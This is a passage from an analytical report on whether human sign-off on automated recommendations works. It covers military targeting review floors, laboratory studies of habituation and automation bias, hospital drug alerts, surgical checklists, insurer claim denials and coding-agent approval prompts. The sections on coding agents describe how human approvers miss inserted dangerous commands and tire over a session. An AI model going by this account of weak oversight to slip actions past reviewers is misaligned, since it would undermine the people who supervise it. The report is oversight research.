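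In a government evaluation, 80 per cent of local job centres concluded that the system should change, and 44 per cent called it useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mostly to lack of time, and also to clerks' fear that a supervisor might question an override later. Clerks had to justify overriding the computer's result but could accept it without giving a reason.

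Some clerks avoided the problem by changing the answers they typed in so that the system would produce the group they wanted. They made the decision themselves without an override. AlgorithmWatch found that in many other offices the computer in effect made the decision. Those offices would have logged no override either. The government promised to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified which personal data the system could use.

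### The five-second floor

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement, a minimum that the Senate bills leave out. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot wait that long would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the example of Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds.

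The lower limit comes from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of the traffic. Their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds and then levels off. ARI's upper limit comes from combat identification (telling friend from enemy), where delays of roughly ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse. Five seconds falls between these limits.

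The driving research is decent evidence that one or two seconds are too few, but much weaker evidence that five are enough, because a driver looks directly at the road and has seen thousands of similar roads. ARI's own example is a naval officer who has time to read a 94 per cent confidence score but not to ask whether the radio signal behind it really came from the vessel in the image. In five seconds she could perhaps ask that question, but she could hardly answer it. The evidence for the upper limit is weaker still. A ten-second lag in position updates leaves the operator looking at old positions, but an officer who waits five seconds in front of a live display still sees current ones.

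ARI also draws on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI argues that at ten seconds or less the distinction between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with its five-second minimum. The two intervals are not quite the same, since the five seconds would run from the recommendation to the launch. ARI concedes that five seconds might not have saved the Tornado, and says that commanders could require longer where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

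ARI describes time as "a necessary but insufficient condition" for human judgment. Time seems clearly insufficient, since operators also need training, a display of the reasons behind a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it. Whether time is necessary depends on when the judgment takes place. An officer judging a particular target at the moment of attack needs a few seconds. But a tank commander who switches on Trophy has decided in advance to treat anything that flies at the tank like a rocket as a rocket, and ARI accepts that kind of advance judgment in its exemptions.

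### How five seconds can pass

An officer can wait out the five seconds, or click after half a second and let the software hold the shot for the remaining four and a half. ARI expects its minimum review time to make human approval the default, but unless the statute explicitly requires approval, a weapon could count down five seconds and fire if nobody objects.

The five-second minimum also would not limit how many targets one officer reviews at once. An officer who reviewed the 1,000 nominations one at a time, for five seconds each, would finish in 83 minutes. If the officer instead reviewed forty targets during the same five seconds, each would get an average of an eighth of a second of attention. Congress could prevent this by also prohibiting one officer's review periods from overlapping.

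A minimum time between recommendation and engagement would hardly matter for planned strikes. Suppose software nominates a warehouse at six in the morning, an analyst approves it two seconds later, and aircraft hit it at nine. The strike complies easily because the interval is three hours. A rule for planned strikes would have to apply to the time the analyst has the file open, which reviewers can pad.

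The floor would still rule out any weapon that attacks people or vehicles within five seconds of selecting them, unless it had an exemption or a waiver. Manufacturers would have to build in a pause before the weapon attacks. Another Patriot accident in Iraq suggests why this could help. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. The director either did not know that it would do this or forgot under pressure. Five seconds is not long to notice such a mistake, but a pause with a clear warning would have given the crew some chance to stop the launch.

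The waivers might be the most useful part of the proposal for an auditor. Each would come with a notice to Congress, so outsiders could count them and ask for the reasons. But waivers could also become routine. If every unit in a campaign worked under a standing waiver, the floor would not apply in practice, and ARI's outline leaves open how long a waiver could last.

### Several reviewers, the same files

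Override rates and review times are most informative when several reviewers have seen the same cases. If one cell rejects 3 per cent of its nominations and another rejects 12 per cent, the second may have received worse nominations. Headquarters can rule out that explanation by giving the same 1,000 files to two reviewers who work separately.

Suppose that each of them rejects 100. Two perfect reviewers reject the same 100 files, while two random reviewers share about 10 rejections. Two reviewers like the fairly good one in the table, who each catch 60 errors and make their mistakes independently, share about 38, of which 36 are errors and 2 are sound. The overlap therefore helps distinguish more accurate pairs of reviewers from less accurate ones, even when their override rates are identical. It also reduces the work of checking, because with 38 rejections in common, a senior analyst can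 first examine the 124 files that one reviewer rejected and the other approved.

Two reviewers can also agree because they take the same shortcut. If each rejects the 100 lowest scores without opening a file, they agree perfectly, so headquarters should also compare their rejections with the machine's ranking. Planting an error with a high score would test for this more directly. Neither reviewer will catch a mistake that isn't visible on the screen, such as missing a family that moved in after the newest photograph.

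Review times can be compared across reviewers in the same way. Attentive reviewers should tend to slow down on the same difficult files, while someone who spends the same few seconds on every file probably isn't reading. A mandatory minimum can help reveal inattention. If the software unlocks the approve button after five seconds and nine in ten approvals arrive during the sixth, most of the reviewers are probably just waiting for the button.

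These comparisons become less reliable once reviewers' careers depend on the results. Reviewers who learn that headquarters rewards agreement can settle on a common rule, and those who learn that it looks for approvals in the sixth second can wait until the ninth. Headquarters would probably do better to run the comparisons irregularly and without notice, and to treat an unusual result as a reason to examine the files.

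## Experiments on repeated approval and deference to machines

Real reviewers become more or less careful as they work, whereas the careful and careless reviewers in these calculations stayed that way through all 1,000 files. Experimenters have measured how attention changes when the same prompt keeps coming back, when errors are rare, and when a machine has already proposed an answer. Most of their participants were students or paid volunteers, and their mistakes caused no deaths.

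### The same prompt again

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Bonnie Anderson, Brock Kirwan, Anthony Vance and colleagues looked for it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). They repeatedly showed people the same computer security warnings in a scanner that tracks blood flow, a rough guide to which parts of the brain are active. Activity in the visual areas dropped steeply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Activity fell much less when the warnings changed in appearance between showings.

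*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) followed people through a five-day working week. Their attention to security warnings declined, though it partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing. The field result matters more for sign-offs, because a weaker visual response is not necessarily a fault, since someone who knows a form well needs less effort to read it.

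A target reviewer mostly has to notice when the content of a familiar screen changes. Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this in 2013 by making people answer the same pop-up dialog many times and then changing the text in one field. Their follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), compared people who had seen the dialog a few times with people who had seen it often. With an ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. More people responded when the dialog made them wait before they could dismiss it. But only the designs that made people act on the text, for example by typing it, worked as well after many repetitions as after a few.

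This suggests that typing in a key detail is a better use of an officer's time than waiting for a greyed-out button. If the officer who approves the warehouse has to type in the date of the newest photograph, a six-week-old image becomes hard to miss. But this method covers only the fields the designer thought of, and officers might learn to copy a date without thinking about it. The experiments were also far shorter than a military campaign.

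Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this kind of research to software agents that repeatedly ask users for permission. Users who approve prompt after prompt develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that oversight "degrades the overseer", because people who mostly watch a machine lose the skills they would need to correct it. They recommend rotating overseers and adding deliberate friction at important steps. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so it gives little idea of how fast the decline sets in.

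### When errors are rare

Even a reviewer who never tires may miss bad files in a good system, because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that an image contained none.

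The effect already appears at prevalences well above one in a hundred. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 40 per cent when they appeared in a tenth. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of items that turned up more than 1 per cent of the time and only 27 per cent of those that turned up less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of that gap may arise because players get little practice at recognising items they almost never see.

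Some of these misses are errors in responding. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people often pressed "nothing there" out of habit, realised their mistake and corrected it if they could change their answer. But in later experiments with harder images, such as X-rays of luggage, people went on missing rare targets even when they had to slow down and could correct themselves, so an undo button or a short delay is not a complete solution. A minimum review time gives reviewers a chance to undo a habitual response but may not change what they expect to find.

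*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated *sensitivity*, how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence they want before they say that a target is there. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported the most extreme effects, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

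A short model shows why a careful person would behave this way. Suppose that reading a file leaves the officer with a level of suspicion x. For sound nominations x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for wrong ones the mean is d. The officer rejects a file when x exceeds a threshold k. If a share p of the files is wrong and the officer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best threshold lies where a file is equally likely to be wrong or sound:

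k = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d

With d = 2, the same officer with the same eyesight produces the following results from 1,000 nominations.

| Wrong nominations | Threshold k | Errors rejected | Errors approved | Sound targets rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 421 | 79 | 79 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46 | 54 | 16 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 3.3 | about 1 | about 9 | fewer than 1 | 0.15% |

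Better software still reduces wrongful approvals, from 54 to 9 when its errors fall from 100 to 10. But the officer now catches a tenth of the errors instead of almost half, so an army that tested its reviewers on the old software and assumed the same catch rate would expect only about 5 wrongful approvals. The software and the reviewer are not independent safeguards, because improving the software makes the reviewer less effective. In the last row, the officer reads every file but overrides only about three in 2,000, which an auditor reading a monthly report could mistake for rubber-stamping.

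Real searchers don't follow the formula exactly, but it suggests a remedy. If the officer treats a mistaken approval as C times worse than a mistaken refusal, the threshold falls by ln(C)/d. In the last row, C = 99 brings it back to 1, and the officer again catches about 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects about 157 sound targets. Laboratory experiments also found that people miss fewer rare targets when they have more reason to find them, whether that reason is a reward (*Graded prioritisation of targets in search*) or motivation (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). A commander who wants reviewers to catch rare errors therefore has to accept many unnecessary refusals, which a cap on overrides would forbid.

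Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each decision whether they were right made the shift larger. Most of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one. Experiments by Wolfe's group got better results from short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, separated by longer stretches without feedback. People remained more willing to report a target after the burst ended.

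### When a machine has already answered

In both of those situations the reviewer still has to form a view of the file, whereas a recommendation supplies one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied the consequences in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task with gauges to monitor. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to announce (errors of *omission*), and they followed its wrong instructions even though their training and fully reliable gauges contradicted it (errors of *commission*). This tendency to follow a machine against other evidence is *automation bias*. A target reviewer who approves a bad nomination commits an error of commission, while overlooking a school beside the target because the software did not flag it would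 be an error of omission.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-trust them, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave similarly, a one-day introduction to a targeting system could make them more deferential than no introduction. However, the respondents were members of the public, and a short survey task is very different from doing a job.

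Shaw and Nave (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the most widely quoted recent experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

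That figure overstates the deference, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without a chatbot solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. A better measure is how far wrong advice lowered this rate. Participants with access to a chatbot solved 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it, and 71 per cent when it was right. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

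The second experiment added a 30-second limit. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) wrote that the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI. Shaw and Nave do report an odds ratio of 3.19, but it comes from a model that pools all three of their experiments, and its confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88. The ratio also compares following the wrong answer with rejecting it *and* solving the puzzle. In the timed experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it.

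The time limit made people worse at the puzzles. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the share of puzzles solved despite wrong advice fell from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. For a targeting cell, the experiment is decent evidence that people reason worse when hurried, but weak evidence that they defer more. The tasks also differ, because an officer can stop a strike without knowing what the building is, while a participant who rejected the chatbot's answer still had to find the right one.

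In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants did not follow an automated aid blindly. They complied with 75.3 per cent of its correct recommendations for manoeuvres and 56.6 per cent of its wrong ones. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed its mistakes. Poor advice can still help when people can check it. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched for a letter T among Ls, with boxes marking where the target might be. Those whose boxes were right only half the time still did better than those with no boxes. Participants could tell whether a box held a T by looking carefully, but an officer may study a file just as carefully and still not know whether a warehouse holds rockets.

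Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students. The physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they believed was 96 per cent accurate. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's actual accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0, and the physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Half of the physicians also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline.

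So the physicians could still hear the murmurs, but many changed a right answer to a wrong one. Answering first did not protect them. In the last block, physicians who answered first scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for the others. This conflicts with the experiments Green cited in favour of a preliminary judgment. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine, since their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. With 24 people in each group and a single task, the study is too limited to justify abandoning the technique, but it is a reason to test it on targeting staff before relying on it.

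Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards, without a prompt, that the AI had got worse, yet the group's override rate had at least doubled. The published averages allow an override rate of at most 29 per cent in the first block. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58 per cent accuracy means that the physicians rejected 58 per cent of the recommendations. A hospital that tracked the override rate across its staff could have detected the decline sooner. This is a good reason to collect the figure, even though it is a poor measure of any one reviewer.

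### Answerable for what?

Officers who must sign off on a decision know that somebody may ask them about it later. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar flight task to test whether such accountability makes people check a machine more carefully. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, but those accountable for something else, such as how fast they responded, did not. By analogy, there is no particular reason to expect officers to scrutinize targets better because they are accountable for clearing the queue or completing every field.

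Professional pilots responded less well. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is weaker evidence because more careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already work under licences, checks and recordings, so one more instruction from an experimenter may have added little. Another instruction might also add little for officers who already sign dozens of forms a day.

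The pilots also tended to remember warning signs that had not been there, and they explained their decisions by describing the evidence they would have expected to see. An officer who types a rationale after approving a strike could make the same mistake in good faith. The record would then describe a sensible review that never took place, and an investigator who interviewed the officer would hear the same account.

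Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people generally made better judgments when they expected to be judged on their procedure than when they expected to be judged only on the outcome. Accountability for accuracy did help in the flight experiments, but there a careful person could always get the right answer from the gauges. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked for judgments about uncertain facts, where careful people are often wrong and careless people are sometimes right by luck. Targeting looks more like their task, especially when nobody can count the dead under a collapsed building.

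This may favour a mandatory record, which is about procedure, but only under certain conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the field in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability leads to self-critical thinking only when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and has not revealed a preferred answer. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift towards it, and those who learn of the audience only after committing themselves mostly defend what they have done.

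A typed rationale in a targeting system meets few of these conditions. The officer usually knows which decision headquarters prefers, and the form shows which words it accepts. An officer who fills in the field after clicking approve may use it to defend the decision. An interview with an experienced analyst from another unit, about a few cases the officer cannot predict, would come much closer to meeting the conditions. The officer would have to know about the interviews in advance, and the interviewer would have to be as interested in bad approvals as in bad refusals.

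Rewards for accuracy have a clearer effect, at least when mistakes are common. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. They also followed more of its right answers, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent for paid participants working without it.

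The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment that found a smaller benefit. Participants consulted a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised their accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, still below the 27 per cent people reached without AI.

Neither result would transfer easily to an accurate targeting system. Shaw and Nave combined the payment with feedback, and because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people kept seeing reasons to distrust it. If only one nomination in a hundred were wrong, a reviewer given feedback would see that the machine was right 99 times out of 100. Research on rare targets suggests this could make the reviewer more likely to approve.

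### From volunteers to crews under fire

None of these participants had a commander waiting for an answer or comrades within range of the target, which could change the results in either direction. Danger might make a crew more alert, as rewards do in the laboratory. It might also reverse which error is treated as worse in the threshold model. An officer who believes that a missed rocket launcher will kill friends that evening has a reason to approve doubtful targets, even if the officer understands the software well. Laboratories can imitate noise and deadlines, but not loyalty, rank or fear. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the effects of rarity as underexplored even for stress combined with a need for speed.

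Soldiers also train together for months on one system, which could teach them where it fails or merely to trust it. A warning about its errors might keep them from trusting it too much. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts in a simulated medical task adopted less of an AI's bias after being warned about its mistakes. No experiment described here followed a trained crew through weeks of real approvals, so the rate at which such a crew's scrutiny declines is unknown.

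The rarity effect is the most likely to carry over, because it appears with letters, tools, luggage and medical images, and in professionals as well as novices. Deference also recurs across very different tasks, but Shaw and Nave's participants, the users of the manoeuvring aid and the physicians all rejected some wrong advice. Users of the aid rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, and so did Shaw and Nave's participants, except under the 30-second limit. A human reviewer is therefore likely to stop some bad strikes even when the software is persuasive. How many depends heavily on how common errors are in the files and on what the reviewer stands to lose by refusing, so a catch rate measured in a classroom with plentiful errors will probably be too high for a real operations room where errors are rare.

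## Sign-offs observed in hospitals, insurance and coding agents

Hospitals, insurers and software companies have months or years of approvals by people doing their ordinary jobs, which laboratories lack. In some cases researchers could compare the log of these approvals with other evidence, such as an observer's notes, patients' later health, or the response to a deliberately inserted dangerous command.

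### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another medicine the patient takes. The doctor can accept the alert or override it. A lazy doctor overrides it, which produces a high override rate, whereas a lazy reviewer of military targets agrees with the machine and produces a low one.

Doctors override most alerts. A review published in 2006 reported override rates between 49 and 96 per cent. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, gives the same range but cites a different study for it.

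The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions of this explanation on three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and almost 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

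One explanation for why clinicians ignore alerts is that they have too much to sort through. Acceptance of reminders was about 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and about 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts.

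The second version is the habituation seen in the laboratory. Ancker and colleagues found no sign of this in six newly introduced reminders. Responses peaked early and then declined for only one, which concerned flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are few, however, and an earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial found that the response rate fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. If targeting staff resemble these clinicians, useless or repeated prompts on each file may do more harm than a large number of files. The evidence for this is only a correlation across clinicians, though, and nobody assigned the reminders at random.

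Doctors can also be right to override most alerts. According to the 2025 review, one large hospital showed its doctors an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92 per cent were clinically insignificant. A perfect doctor would have acted on about 4 alerts and overridden the other 44, a rate of 92 per cent. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have had a rate of 100 per cent, only slightly higher. The hospital then cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent. If the remaining 12 included all 4 useful ones, the perfect doctor's rate would fall to 67 per cent while the careless doctor's stayed at 100, so the override rate would distinguish the two doctors much better.

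Some alerts are poorly designed and go off when they shouldn't. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning about suicidal patients that goes off for any diagnosis such as depression on the patient's problem list, even if the patient came in for something else. Better-targeted alerts do better. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63 per cent of warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. They accepted only 40 per cent when the patient had taken such a drug before, but overriding the warning could be sensible if the drug had caused no trouble.

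An override may not mean that a doctor rejected an alert's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The most common reason, given for 33 per cent of the overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27.1 per cent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If these doctors did what they wrote, they rejected the advice in only about 37 per cent of the alerts. But they may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest. The patients' charts could settle this, because they would show whether the dose was lowered.

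### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items and three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team discusses what might go wrong. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that no sponge or instrument is missing and that specimens have the right labels. Most of the items require staff to talk to each other, and someone then ticks a box to record that they did.

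In an early test of the surgical checklist, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues introduced it in eight hospitals around the world. They reported in 2009, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. They compared about 7,700 patients before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements could explain part of the fall. They also tracked six basic safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. Even with researchers present, the share of patients who received all six rose only from about a third to a little over half.

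From July 2010, Ontario hospitals had to publish their compliance with surgical safety checklists, and they reported figures close to 100 per cent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

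The checklist may have had a modest benefit in Ontario. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase, which excludes anything like the halving in the first study. Ontario's patients were also much less likely to die in the first place, which left less room for improvement. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote that he thought the checklist had probably failed because teams were not really using it, and that true compliance was far below the reported 98 per cent.

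Leape had no observations from Ontario's operating theatres, but researchers elsewhere have compared the paperwork with practice. At a children's hospital in Houston, records showed that staff had completed the checks before the first cut in every operation. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Shauna Levy and colleagues sent observers to 142 operations and found that the team did not carry out every item in any of them.

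Sharon Pickering and colleagues' *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (2013) reports on 294 observed operations in Britain, where the checklist was also compulsory. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87 per cent of operations and the final pause in only 9 per cent. When they paused before the cut, they shared all the required information in 55 per cent of cases, and the whole team was present in 77 per cent. A form that recorded only whether this pause took place could therefore show fairly high compliance, while one that also required full attendance and discussion would show low compliance, even if staff completed both honestly.

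The checklist seems to help when people use it. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The random order makes their *Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes* stronger evidence than a plain before-and-after comparison. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals volunteered for a programme that trained teams and helped them adapt the checklist. Their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that volunteer are probably keener on safety in other ways, so the programme may explain only part of the difference.

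Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) analysed more than 25,000 operations at a hospital in Utrecht. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those whose checklist was recorded as fully completed had less than half the odds of dying, while those with a partly completed one did no better. This must partly be because teams rushing to save a dying patient are more likely to skip items. Researchers could compare the two groups only because staff had left some checklists incomplete, which is impossible when every record is complete, as in Houston.

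This suggests that a checklist can improve targeting decisions if the team discusses its items, but that requiring hospitals or targeting cells to report completion does not reliably produce that discussion. An observer with a copy of the form can easily count how many items a targeting team discusses, at least during an exercise.

### Denials in batches

At Cigna, a large American health insurer, the sign-off times were revealing even without an observer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by ProPublica's reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes the company's PxDx system. PxDx compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial and queues it for one of Cigna's doctors to sign. Many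 states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty denials at a time took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second per patient. Unlike naviHealth's case managers, these doctors apparently agreed with the computer without needing a numerical target.

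Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system, PxDx, speeds up payment for routine tests. It later added that PxDx covers common, low-cost procedures, uses simple code matching rather than AI, and applies only after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. This fairly answers the charge that PxDx endangers patients, although a patient who gets an unexpected bill may well avoid the test next time.

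The reply does little to defend the signature. If the decision only requires matching two codes, the software has already done that and the doctor adds nothing. But 1.2 seconds is not enough time if the decision requires medical judgment. A doctor is most likely involved because the law or the company's contracts require one, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling.

Appeals could reveal the mistakes, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. Many would presumably pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence that the denials were right.

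### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Coding agents are programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A few months later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

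Neither figure proves carelessness. If three commands in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they don't accept whatever it proposes.

An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and in each session one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent of them. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

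Even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would approve most of the dangerous commands. They may be more careful, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose. The decline over a session might partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them, and Anthropic does not report assigning the positions at random. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check works.

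The published counts also show that testers caught few of the commands that the check missed. Testers and the check both stopped 137 commands, the check alone stopped 800, testers alone stopped 6, and 110 got past both. Testers therefore caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the check's. Testers and the check probably tended to miss the same commands, which makes a person a weaker second safeguard than the testers' overall catch rate suggests.

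Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and attributed part of the problem to user review in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains, so the sign-off is uninformed even if the user thinks about it for a minute first.

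Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they review coding agents' code and approve their actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. An organisation that checks how carefully people review finished work may therefore learn little about how they approve the steps along the way. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices reported more careless approval than others, even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more careless approval for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports, but they give little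 support to the idea that higher stakes automatically make people check more.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards all code.

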